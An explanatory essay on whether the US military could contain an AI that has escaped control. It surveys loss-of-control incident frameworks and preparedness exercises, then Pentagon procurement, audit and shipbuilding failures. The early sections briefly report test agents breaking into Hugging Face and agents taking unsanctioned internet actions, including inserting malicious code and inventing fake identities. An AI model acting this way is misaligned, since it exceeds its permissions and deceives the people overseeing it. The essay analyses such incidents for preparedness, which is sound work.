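# Could the US Military Respond Effectively to a Dangerous AI? Procurement, Naval Capacity, Recent Performance and Mobilisation

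## The dispute and what would count as an effective response

The United States spends about a trillion dollars a year on its armed forces. The Pentagon, officially the Department of Defense, runs them and has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. As AI systems have grown more capable, researchers and officials have begun to ask whether these forces could deal with a dangerous AI, meaning a system that is acting, or about to act, outside its operators' control in a way that threatens serious harm. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month later the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, Edacheril Mathew, warned that autonomous agents may increasingly replace human hackers in carrying out large cyberattacks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous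 AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*.

People who doubt that the military could cope tend to cite its record of late weapons, over-budget ships and disappointing recent operations. Those who disagree point to past emergencies in which governments that had looked slow moved very fast. Both sides argue by analogy, since no government has yet had to fight an AI.

### The two arguments

The sceptical argument runs roughly as follows:

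1. American defence institutions are slow, costly and often badly run.
2. A dangerous AI would demand speed and competence from whoever had to stop it.
3. Institutions that are slow and badly run in ordinary times stay that way in an emergency.
4. So the US military would probably fail against a dangerous AI.

Sceptics often leave step 3 unstated, though their conclusion does not follow without it. Few people dispute step 1. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports that major new weapons take years to arrive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, used autonomous drones as a test case to examine the barriers that will slow the military's adoption of AI, while the Pentagon's leadership wants an "AI-first" force. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, credits the Trump administration with bold steps but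 still judges the federal government "not fully prepared", citing pay caps, slow hiring and dysfunctional procurement.

The online essay *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* makes a sharper version of the argument. If AI makes technology advance much faster than before, even a short purchasing delay leaves the military with badly outdated equipment, and a rival with a small budget could overmatch it. However, the rival in that essay is a private company or a clique inside the government that secretly builds weapons, with human leaders and a need for factories. An AI that has escaped its operators' control might not have human leaders or need factories, so the argument only partly applies.

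The reply has a similar shape:

1. Peacetime performance reflects peacetime money, rules and priorities.
2. In an emergency that they recognise, governments change all of these, sometimes within weeks.
3. So peacetime performance predicts emergency performance poorly.
4. So slow procurement is weak evidence that the military would fail against a dangerous AI.

The change in step 2 is usually called mobilisation, the rapid redirection of money, industry, people and legal powers to an emergency, as when American factories turned to war production in the 1940s. The reply removes a reason to expect failure without giving any reason to expect success.

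It also rests on two conditions, which people who make this kind of argument have been fairly open about. The 2016 essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* argues that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. But it acknowledges that people are more likely to sleepwalk into a catastrophe if it arrives too fast for them to react, or if it is unclear whether it will happen at all. Both could easily be true of a catastrophe caused by a dangerous AI.

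People disagree about whether officials and the public would recognise the emergency. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* recounts an exchange in which the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined a future where AI systems cause billions of dollars of damage and the news forgets each incident within days, and Stefan Schubert answered that people would react far more strongly. On the sceptics' side, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* argues that as of August 2025 governments had produced nothing close to a serious response, and that officials might go on treating AI as an ordinary technology. But that evidence is about how governments respond to warnings, while the reply to the sceptics is about what governments do once the damage has begun.

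In an emergency, a president can waive a rule in an afternoon, but institutional habits take longer to change. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War*, Tyler Cowen asked whether laws or habit kept American forces from tinkering quickly with drones. Kirchhoff, who helped found the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, blamed "completely cultural inertia", and his optimism about a fast-moving American drone industry was for "a longer conflict". The reply that an emergency would sweep away such obstacles is therefore much more plausible for a crisis that lasts months than for one that lasts a weekend.

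### Three cases

Where the AI is running strongly affects how long a crisis lasts and who can end it, so three cases need separate treatment.

In the *confined* case, the system runs only on its developer's computers, though its actions may reach further. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to win approval. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, but they were still running on its own machines, so it could stop them without military help. After noticing odd data transfers, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*.

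In the *spread* case, copies of the system run on other people's computers, perhaps in several commercial data centres, but authorities can still stop it if they accept severe disruption. They might have to shut down whole regions of a cloud provider, disrupting the hospitals and banks that depend on it.

In the *worldwide* case, copies of the AI run on so many machines, including household devices, in so many countries that no single government can reach them all.

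Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the most detailed attempt to sort such incidents by what a government could do about them. The paper starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". Gruetzemacher's main division is between these two cases. If regaining control is extremely costly, a government needs a plan for containing the system, eliminating it and recovering afterwards, but no such plan helps if regaining control is impossible. The second case need not end in extinction, and might instead leave humanity with a permanently bad or marginal future.

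Extremely costly incidents then divide by cause. In an adversarial incident the AI is deliberately working against human control, so the response should climb a ladder of harsher and harsher measures, with officials authorising each rung and holding it until they have verified that the threat is gone. In an accidental incident nothing is plotting. Many AI systems may be interacting too fast for people to follow, for example. Here Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash, which operators can reset quickly. The measures themselves fall into three classes:

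- Class 0 measures reach no further than a single data centre. Examples are closer monitoring, isolating a system or a kill switch.
- Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure. Authorities shut down computing clusters or cloud regions, break up networks and disable robots.
- Class 2 measures are emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as electric power, which would probably harm billions of people through lost medicine, food and water.

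Under this scheme, a government should use a class of measure only when the damage from the AI approaches the damage the measure itself would do. The confined case corresponds to Class 0 and the spread case to Class 1. The worldwide case either corresponds to Class 2 or is impossible to counter, depending on how capable the AI is. A worldwide swarm of fairly simple self-copying agents would be very hard to eradicate but might never threaten to take over anything. Gruetzemacher also expects few incidents in which an AI occupies just two or three data centres, because an AI that gets beyond one will probably be in many. For a short time after an escape, a capable system may still depend on computers that someone can identify, and responding then is far easier than responding a week later.

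The scheme's definition covers only catastrophic incidents, yet Class 0 includes events that a developer can stop without help. A more serious gap is that Gruetzemacher sets aside detection and verification, even though a Class 2 shutdown requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real. Gruetzemacher concedes that reaching that confidence may take time.

No institution, however efficient, could respond effectively to an impossible incident, so failing to do so would not show that the Pentagon is incompetent. The Pentagon's competence matters in costly incidents. It also matters beforehand, because some precautions could turn an impossible incident into a costly one. Gruetzemacher's examples include robots with hardware that stops them working unless human-controlled equipment keeps renewing their authorisation, and power plants with physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack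 can bypass. Somebody has to install these precautions in peacetime, under peacetime budgets and rules, so the reply about mobilisation does not address whether that would happen.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) draw the lines differently in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They place 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, and distinguish three degrees. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging and containable at great cost, close to Gruetzemacher's extremely costly incidents. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They found no agreed definition of "loss of control". In American defence documents it can refer to an enemy taking over a nuclear weapon, to stolen information or to a near-accident in air combat, so military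 officers and AI researchers could easily misunderstand each other in an emergency.

### What a response needs

For practical purposes, loss of control means that responsible people can no longer stop or contain an AI system's consequential actions in time. Under Eurasia Review's test, people have to detect the problem, decide what to do, intervene and confirm that the intervention worked before the harm becomes unacceptable. A response is effective if it completes these steps in time and does less damage than it prevents.

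The best available list of what officials would want comes from RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour exercise four times. Players acted as the president's senior security advisers and faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second stage, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's networks. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. Their requests are evidence of what experienced people think they lack, but don't prove that it would work. Several players thought that by the second stage an effective response might be nearly impossible.

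Their requests and the gaps other researchers have found amount to six requirements. Some depend on existing forces, meaning the people, weapons, networks and stocks available on the day a crisis begins, while others depend on equipment not yet bought.

| Requirement | What it involves | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone sees that an AI is outside its operators' control, and superiors believe it | Existing monitoring, above all at AI companies |
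| Attribution | Analysts establish whether an AI, a state or a criminal group caused the attack | Existing analysts and help from AI companies |
| Decision | Officials choose a course while it can still work | Existing people, plans and rehearsals |
| Legal power | The law lets officials order shutdowns and compel companies | Statutes, with nothing to buy |
| Means | Operators can switch off, isolate or disable the system | Existing cyber forces and company controls at first; new purchases for built-in shutdown switches, secure communications and special weapons |
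| Endurance | The country and its forces keep working through the attack and the shutdowns | Existing stocks and backups at first; new purchases more and more as the crisis drags on |

Noticing a dangerous AI depends partly on knowing the warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven, including covert scheming and the manipulation of human operators. Attribution worried the RAND players because the right response to a Chinese attack was nearly the opposite of the right response to a rogue AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. As one remedy, the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes a single senior White House official who receives a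 weekly risk assessment and can convene that response.

None of this involves shipbuilding. A military that takes ten years to deliver an aircraft may still be able to read network logs and call a cloud provider, so evidence about procurement is mainly relevant to means and endurance. Other kinds of delay could weaken the other capabilities on the list. The RAND players observed that most AI talent is in private companies, so the pay caps and slow hiring that Mahmood describes weaken attribution even if every weapon arrives on schedule.

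Procurement affects means and endurance differently depending on how long the crisis lasts. If it lasts days, nothing the Pentagon orders after the start will arrive in time, so the military must rely on earlier purchases. Past delays then leave it with missing backups or obsolete networks. If the crisis lasts a year, mobilisation and the speed of new production also matter.

Software may be an exception. Army Cyber Command began building AI agents for a handful of roles in April 2026, and by October it had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of them, according to its commander in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Six months is quick compared with the time it takes to build a warship. But humans still check all of the agents' work, and defending a network against ordinary intruders is easier than hunting a capable AI across other people's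 computers.

### Who would respond

The Pentagon would be one of several participants. Its specialists in this field belong to US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks. General Joshua Rudd leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. In 2026 he set up a joint task force to get commercial AI models running safely on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

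Within the United States, civilian agencies respond first. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan dates from 2016, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft update in December 2024. *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a late November article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that relayed *Newsweek*, still described the framework as the 2016 plan and the draft update. The draft includes a severity scale from zero ("white") to five ("black"). Level five is an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

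Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan* describes who leads each part of the response under the draft plan. CISA helps victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and the FBI investigate, and the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. The organisation under attack manages its own recovery, so the Pentagon would lead recovery from an attack on its own networks. CISA says the plan is not a step-by-step manual.

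AI companies hold much of what the agencies would need: the monitoring records, the people who understand the model and, in the confined case, the ability to shut it down. Under the draft, the federal government would normally stay out of a private firm's own response to an incident that affects it. That makes sense when hackers have robbed the firm, but less sense when the firm's own AI system is the intruder.

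## How the Pentagon buys weapons and why it takes so long

A new American weapon goes through seven stages. A military service states a need, the Pentagon asks for money, Congress provides it, a company wins a contract, engineers develop the weapon, testers try it out and the first units receive it. The process ends at initial capability, when those units can use the weapon for its purpose. For the most expensive weapons, the process usually takes more than ten years.

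Whether that would matter against a dangerous AI depends partly on where the years go.

### From a stated need to a working weapon

The Army's Long Range Hypersonic Weapon, for example, ran into trouble at several stages. It is a ground-launched missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound, and the Army wants to use it against an enemy's long-range weapons and other urgent targets. The first battery has four launchers and eight missiles, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

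Normally a service starts by writing down what it needs. Until recently, the most important of these documents went to the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top generals and admirals. The Joint Staff circulated them around the Pentagon for comment, and senior officers could send a document back or refuse to approve it. The Joint Staff's guidance allowed 103 days for this process. In an earlier review, GAO found that none of the documents it selected had finished in that time, and that the Joint Staff had never measured how long they took. AIRC (2024), a research centre that studies Pentagon purchasing, reports an average of 336 days for one key document across 20 Navy programs. Special Operations Command, which runs its own streamlined review, averaged 85 days for 15 documents. AIRC wanted other services to try that approach, though not for their largest programs, so some of the difference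 may be because Special Operations Command makes simpler purchases.

The Pentagon's budget process typically begins more than two years before the year of spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A service that identifies a need in late 2026 will therefore usually wait until late 2028 or 2029 for funds, unless it can take them from something else. The deputy secretary of defense, who manages the process, can leave a program out, and Congress can refuse to fund it. When Congress is late in approving funds, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level. GAO found that one of these delayed the Army's order of launchers for its third hypersonic battery by six months.

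Awarding a contract is often quick. The Pentagon's median time from inviting offers to making an award was 41 days in 2019 and 32 days in 2022, according to GAO figures reported by Federal News Network. But that median includes many routine purchases. For contracts above $50 million, GAO found that the median rose by 70 days over the same period. In an older GAO sample of 129 weapons-related contracts, the time to award ranged from under 30 days to at least four years, according to ExecutiveGov.

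A losing bidder can also challenge the award. GAO received 1,587 such cases across the federal government in fiscal year 2026, according to The National Law Review's *GAO’s FY 2026 Bid Protest Report* (2026). GAO upheld only 10% of the protests it decided on their merits, but about half of all protesters got some relief, mostly because agencies chose to correct their mistakes before GAO ruled.

Development takes far longer than any of this. According to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, engineers first compare possible concepts, then mature the technology and draw up preliminary designs. Detailed design and prototypes come later. At each major decision point, a senior official called the milestone decision authority can hold the program back.

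The hypersonic weapon's software was more complex than the program office expected, partly because the Army shares the missile with the Navy and had to integrate two sets of software. Flight tests exposed further problems. The two services paused production until the missil​e had flown successfully from the Army's own launcher, which it did in late 2024. The Army then expected to field its first battery no earlier than early 2026, over two years after its original goal. As of January 2026, the Navy had not settled the design of the missile for the third battery.

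The waits for approval, money and a contract come from rules, which Congress and the president could change within days in an emergency if they wanted to. Engineering and testing would still take years, although more money and more tolerance for risk could shorten them. The surest way to avoid the wait for development is to buy something that already exists, as the Pentagon did when it rushed armoured vehicles to Iraq. So in an AI crisis lasting a year, the military could probably get many more of the secure radios or network tools that companies already make, but probably not a newly designed kind of weapon.

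### What the 12-year average measures

GAO's July 2026 assessment, the 24th in a yearly series, covers 104 programs that the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion developing and buying. That sum leaves out classified programs and the cost of running the weapons. Of the 104, 75 are major defense acquisition programs, meaning roughly that the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion developing each one or more than $4.5 billion buying it. Another 23 are on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and six have not formally started. GAO used the Pentagon's own cost and schedule records, sent a questionnaire to 72 programs and interviewed officials, so much of the evidence is what program offices report about themselves.

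A major program now takes just over 12 years on average to go from its formal start to initial capability. That figure leaves out any time a service spent beforehand agreeing on what it needed.

The 75 programs behind the average fall into three groups:

- 43 have already reached initial capability, and took 132 months on average, or 11 years.
- 17 have not reached it yet, and expect to take 149 months on average, or more than 12 years.
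- 15 have no date, or have a classified one, so they don't count towards either figure.

The first two groups together average about 137 months, a little over 11 years. The headline average is closer to the figure for unfinished programs, so it is largely a forecast, and GAO thinks it is too optimistic. Only two programs officially delayed their initial capability by more than a year in this assessment, compared with six in the previous one. But eight more kept their final date while postponing the tests and production decisions that must come before it. Six programs are still working out new dates after long delays.

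Cancelled programs also drop out of the average delivery time, so cancelling the worst ones can make it look better. In April 2026 the Space Force abandoned the Next Generation Operational Control System, which was supposed to run the GPS satellites from the ground, after more than 13 years of development and more than $7 billion in spending. Initial capability also doesn't mean that the forces have all they need. The Air Force declared it for the KC-46A refuelling aircraft in October 2024, but the program still hasn't delivered all the required equipment.

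The average may also make the Pentagon look slower than it is, because it covers only the largest programs and mixes submarines with missiles. The Pentagon buys spare parts, commercial software and small drones in other ways, and in an AI emergency it would need software much sooner than submarines. The average is therefore a poor guide to how fast the military could buy an AI model that a company already sells.

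Software programs can also be slow, though. The GPS control system was mostly software, and it took longer than the average warplane or ship was supposed to. GAO found in 2019 that the program was leaving out users' feedback and accumulating unsolved problems.

### Why programs start too early and stop too late

GAO blames much of this on incentives. *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, its June 2026 report on waste for a House subcommittee, describes how a program can "fail slow".

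Budget money takes so long to arrive that officials have to secure commitments for years ahead before they know whether the technology works, what the design will look like or how long the work will take. They also set the requirements early, often years before the weapon exists, and judge progress by whether the contractor is meeting them. If the threat changes in the meantime, the program can meet every requirement and still deliver an outdated weapon.

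Once officials have the money, they have good reason to spend it quickly, since another program may take what they don't use. GAO says that the Pentagon too often measures success by money spent instead of capability delivered. An official who reports problems early puts the program's funding at risk, while an optimistic schedule keeps the program going for another year. When the Pentagon can no longer ignore the costs, it usually buys fewer weapons, accepts lower performance from each one and receives them late.

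Meanwhile, the forces have to keep old equipment running. Because new tankers are late, for example, the Air Force spends billions keeping 40- or 50-year-old aircraft flying, which leaves less money for fixing the new ones. Of the 72 major programs with cost data in the July assessment, 46 reported cost increases, totaling $122 billion.

Contractors also respond to incentives. The Pentagon paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery of the F-35 fighter, but its terms let the contractor deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn some of the fee.

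GAO recommends that the Pentagon act more like the most successful commercial companies. These companies reassess each product at least every six months, drop bad ideas early and hold back the largest sums until they have a design that works. They also start with a basic version that customers can use and improve it afterwards. Sixteen of the 48 weapon programs that GAO examined had built or planned such a version.

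The comparison is limited because GAO picked the 14 companies partly for their success, so the sample reveals little about how often the same methods fail. A company can also abandon a market that turns out to be too difficult, while the Air Force can't stop replacing its nuclear missiles just because the job has become expensive. Still, the diagnosis of the incentives doesn't depend on the comparison, and those incentives make the Pentagon less likely to install precautions against a dangerous AI in peacetime. Shutdown controls for power plants, for example, would have to compete for money years ahead with programs that already have contracts, factories and supporters in Congress.

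### The faster route

Congress and the Pentagon have tried for years to bypass the ordinary process. Their main attempt is the middle tier of acquisition, which lets a program skip many of the usual steps if it can produce a prototype or fielded system within five years. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 large middle tier programs in GAO's July assessment.

Five years is enough only if most of the technology already works. Engineers rate how ready a technology is on a scale of technology readiness levels from 1 to 9. GAO generally treats a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, but accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in space is hard. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO reviewed entered the middle tier with immature technologies, some only at level 3 or 4. Eight of those 18 programs are still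 in the middle tier, and seven of the eight still have immature technology.

Another 11 programs started without identifying their critical technologies. The Army put its XM30 armoured vehicle on the route in 2018 but took seven years to list 16 critical technologies, two of which were immature. Under the Pentagon's rules for older programs, the XM30's five-year period began only when it first received funding, in 2021.

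Some results have been poor. The Air Force's project to put new engines on its B-52 bombers started on the middle tier, moved to the ordinary process and is now expected to take 14 years in total. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an aircraft that the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, which made it easier to develop than a hypersonic missile. Its success therefore doesn't prove that requiring mature technology would speed up harder programs. Those programs might just spend the same years in the laboratory before they officially began.

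GAO sees growing evidence that the middle tier route is not delivering usable weapons faster. In July it made one recommendation, that fast programs should start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. However, GAO looked at only the largest of the roughly 110 active middle tier programs. The smaller ones may well be doing better, and they are probably more like what the military would want to buy in a hurry.

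### The headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) combined augmented-reality goggles, sensors and a body-worn computer. It was supposed to overlay information on a soldier's view, much as a fighter pilot's display does. The Army began work in 2018, using the middle tier and hiring Microsoft, which had plenty of experience making products quickly. Eight years later, the Army has spent about $1.8 billion on the system and no unit uses it.

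There were three attempts to build the headset. Soldiers disliked version 1.0 in the Army's operational testing, which means trying equipment under realistic conditions, but the program bought units anyway. Version 1.1 was supposed to be better, but the program never tested it that way. The two versions came to nearly 10,000 headsets. An Army evaluation reported that soldiers found them hard to wear and that they performed no better than the equipment the soldiers already had.

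Version 1.2 was meant to reduce the weight on soldiers' helmets and improve performance in low light. It didn't fix these problems adequately, and in 2025 the Army decided not to produce it. Nearly all the earlier headsets will stay in storage, though the Army may use some for testing. The program cost about $180,000 for each headset it produced. The Army can't reuse the parts because the designers didn't build the system from interchangeable modules.

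In April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of the contract from Microsoft to Anduril, a younger defence company. The Army is now using 400 of the version 1.2 headsets to help design a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command. It says the successor builds on what it learned from IVAS, but soldiers still do not have a working device.

IVAS failed because the Army bought thousands of units before it had good evidence that they worked. Too much paperwork wasn't the cause, since the program had a fast procurement route, a capable commercial supplier and regular comments from soldiers. GAO gives the program full marks for collecting users' feedback but says it failed to act on much of it. If officials bought emergency shutdown devices for data centres in the same way, they might find out only during an attack that nobody could use them.

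### Nine failed audits

The Pentagon also has trouble keeping track of what it owns. It has failed an audit of its accounts every year since 2018, with the ninth failure on 16 November 2026. It is the only major federal agency that has never passed one.

The Pentagon failed its audit because the auditors couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether its accounts were reliable, so they gave no opinion, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*. This doesn't mean that anyone has stolen money. One reason for the failure is the Pentagon's record-keeping. It uses 149 financial management systems, some of which run on 50-year-old code, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026).

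The Pentagon has made some progress towards passing its audit. Its chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, told Reuters that 14 of its 25 separately audited parts had passed, up from 11 a year earlier, and that they held 56% of its assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, citing the trade publication Breaking Defense, reports only 12 passes so far. According to that article, the Pentagon expects four more by February 2027 and will reach 56% only with those included, so the official figure seems to include some results that auditors haven't yet delivered. The department has until the end of 2028 to pass as a whole. Hurst calls this "a time problem", and his staff are using AI tools to check more transactions.

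Most of this has little to do with fighting a dangerous AI, since a general can order an attack without knowing what the Army's buildings are worth. But missing inventories affect how long forces can keep fighting. *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* (Noury, 2025) reports that in the previous year's audit the Pentagon couldn't verify how many spare parts were in the worldwide pool for the F-35, or whether they existed. During weeks of network failures, forces would need to know which parts they had and where, possibly without the computers that normally track them.

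### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The current administration accepts most of the criticism. In April 2025 it issued an executive order telling the Pentagon to put speed first, and in November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a general overhaul. The Pentagon is abolishing the joint requirements process that had the 103-day target. It is also replacing the officials who supervised groups of separate programs with "portfolio acquisition executives", who should be able to move effort and money between related programs and stop the ones that are failing. Congress wrote a version of this into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

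President Trump issued a further order on 30 April 2026 that made fixed-price contracts the default across the government, according to Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog. Under these contracts, the contractor normally pays for any cost overrun. That should discourage reckless promises, but companies may be reluctant to accept such terms for a weapon that nobody yet knows how to build.

The best early evidence of success comes from the Army itself. *From Reform To Results* (Marino, 2026), written for the Army's acquisition support centre, describes the first 60 days of a new portfolio for command and control systems. The portfolio's staff began writing short statements of the problem to be solved instead of long lists of specifications. One such statement could eventually replace more than a thousand older documents. But it predates the new executives, and it will help soldiers only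 if it leads to better equipment.

Nobody has yet shown that a weapon arrived sooner because of the reforms. In June 2026 GAO said it was too early to see tangible results. In December it published another report with the same main title, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, which compares the services' plans with the practices of leading companies. That report still gives 12 years as the average delivery time, and it found that the plans only partly match those practices. For example, they let interested parties contribute to portfolio managers' decisions but don't give the managers full authority to make trade-offs. GAO found that some people in the services hesitated to hand over that much power, and that the services were struggling to integrate requirements, budgets and purchasing after running them separately for so long.

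The average should not be expected to change much after one year, because a weapon started under the new rules in 2026 will take years to reach soldiers even if the rules work very well. The history is discouraging, though, because the middle tier was also a reform meant to produce weapons quickly, and the large programs on it have mostly had the same delays as before.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to carry out the reforms. Of the 48 programs GAO asked, 40 reported staffing problems. In the first half of 2025, the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 employees, or 6.3% of its civilian workforce, for a scheme that paid them to resign, according to MeriTalk. Some program offices reported losing knowledge built up over years, which would be difficult to replace quickly.

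### The case for going slowly

Some of the delay is useful, most clearly the time spent on testing. In February 2025 the Navy test-fired a new missile designed to destroy enemy radars, and the test failed because of a software fault. The Navy refused to accept deliveries until further tests had shown that the missile was safe and worked properly, which contributed to a delay of more than two years. Without testing, pilots might have discovered the fault in combat. GAO criticized the Navy for starting production too soon, so starting it later might have saved time overall.

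Hegseth, however, said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was arguing that troops without a new weapon are in danger too, and that a slightly flawed one may be better than none. That argument is reasonable in wartime and would be stronger in an AI emergency. If a dangerous system were spreading through the country's networks, officials would be right to accept tools that they would normally send back for another year of tests.

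But Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would tell commanders what risks they were taking. It had 126 authorised civilian posts until May 2025, when he ordered them cut to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By that September it had recovered to 45 staff. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, and as of February 2026 it covered 15 of the roughly 110 middle tier efforts. GAO hasn't found a case in which a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts, but having fewer testers also makes faults harder to find.

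Accountability also takes time. GAO says the contracting process exists partly to protect taxpayers. About half of all bid protests bring some relief, so the right to challenge an award seems to catch a fair number of mistakes. Congress could suspend that right in a crisis, but it would then have to trust officials to choose suppliers well under great pressure. The companies best placed to help against a dangerous AI might include the one that built it.

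Finally, some weapons are very hard to make. Moving a technology up a single readiness level can take several years, and it gets harder as the technology nears maturity, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. Procurement reform can't solve engineering problems such as making a missile survive the heat of hypersonic flight. Technical difficulty excuses much of the delay to the Army's hypersonic battery, but not the decisions to buy thousands of headsets that soldiers had already disliked or to order a class of frigates before finishing their design.

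## Why the US Navy struggles to build ships

People who doubt the military's competence cite shipbuilding more readily than almost anything else, partly because ships are easy to count. Testifying to senators for GAO, Oakley (2025), in *Navy Shipbuilding*, said the Navy had no more ships than in 2003, when it released its first 30-year plan for a larger fleet, although its shipbuilding budget had nearly doubled after inflation. The Navy's own leaders hardly dispute the criticism. John Phelan, then Navy secretary, told Congress in 2025 that his best shipbuilding program was six months late and 57% over budget. "All of our programs are a mess," he added, according to Lendon (2026), in *Trump-class battleships could come with a $275 billion price tag*.

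New classes of ship tend to fail because officials commit to them before anyone has finished the design. Older classes arrive late mainly because the shipyards can't keep up with the work. A shortage of welders delays only projects that need welding, but committing too early can ruin almost any government project, including one meant to prepare for a dangerous AI.

### The Constellation frigate

A frigate does many of the same jobs as a destroyer but is smaller, cheaper and less heavily armed. The US Navy retired its last frigates in 2015 and later planned to buy at least 20 of a new type, the Constellation class.

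The frigate was supposed to be a cautious program after the problems with two earlier classes of ship. The Navy had tried to put 12 new technologies into its Zumwalt-class destroyers, and got three ships instead of 32, at $10.6 billion each. The ammunition for their main gun proved too expensive to buy. The Littoral Combat Ship, a smaller ship meant to swap equipment between missions, never received everything the Navy had promised for it. For the frigate, the Navy planned to develop no new systems and told bidders to base their designs on an existing ship, known as a parent design.

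In April 2020 the Navy chose Fincantieri Marinette Marine, an Italian-owned shipyard in Wisconsin, to build the Constellation-class frigate. The design was based on the FREMM, a frigate built for the Italian and French navies. Fincantieri had already made the hull longer and wider in its bid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026). The Navy's program manager compared this to buying a bigger house and said the layout inside would stay largely the same.

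Then the Navy applied its own technical requirements to the foreign design and underestimated how much they would change it. At one point the two designs had about 85% in common. By April 2024 they had under 15% in common. The later figure comes from one unnamed person quoted by the news service USNI News, but Navy officials have since conceded the main point. One said in 2025 that modifying someone else's design "is a lot harder than it seems".

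In August 2022 the Navy certified to Congress that the basic and functional design was 88% complete and let the shipyard start building. Building a ship before its design is finished is called concurrency. It saves time if the remaining design work brings no surprises, but otherwise workers have to wait for drawings or redo what they have built.

The 88% figure was wrong because the Navy had measured progress largely by counting design documents, with little regard for their quality. After GAO objected, the Navy adopted a better measure, and in December 2024 it reported that the design was 70% complete, more than two years after telling Congress it was 88% complete. In the meantime it had kept ordering ships, and by May 2024 it had committed more than $3.4 billion to six of them.

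By October 2024 the frigate was also 759 metric tons, or nearly 13%, heavier than first estimated. Navies add equipment to a warship throughout its decades of service, so one that starts out too heavy can take fewer upgrades. The Navy and the shipyard were still revising the general arrangement drawings, on which all the other drawings depend, and construction had effectively stalled.

Delivery of the first ship slipped from 2026 to April 2029. In November 2025, more than three years after construction began, that ship was reportedly about 12% complete. The Navy then cancelled four of the six ships before the shipyard had started building them. Phelan said the frigate would have cost 80% as much as a destroyer for 60% of the capability. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, officials were still working out what use, if any, the remaining two would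 be.

Using a parent design was reasonable, but it could save time only if the Navy kept most of that design unchanged. The Navy had learned from the Zumwalt to avoid untested technology, but it repeated the more basic mistake of committing money before it knew what it was building.

### The replacement

In December 2025 the Navy announced a new frigate, the FF(X), which will also be based on an existing ship, the National Security Cutter. Ingalls Shipbuilding in Mississippi has already built ten of these patrol ships for the Coast Guard. Ingalls lost the 2020 competition with a design derived from the same cutter.

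The Navy says it will change the design very little. The main addition to the first ships will be a platform for shipping containers that can hold missiles or other equipment. Equipment that is harder to install, such as gear for hunting submarines, will have to wait. The FF(X) will be about 40% smaller than the Constellation, and the Congressional Research Service infers from its designation that it will probably be able to defend itself, but not the ships around it, against air attack. The Navy hopes to get its frigate sooner partly by accepting a less capable ship, which makes sense if the frigate's job is to take over minor missions from destroyers, as officials say it is.

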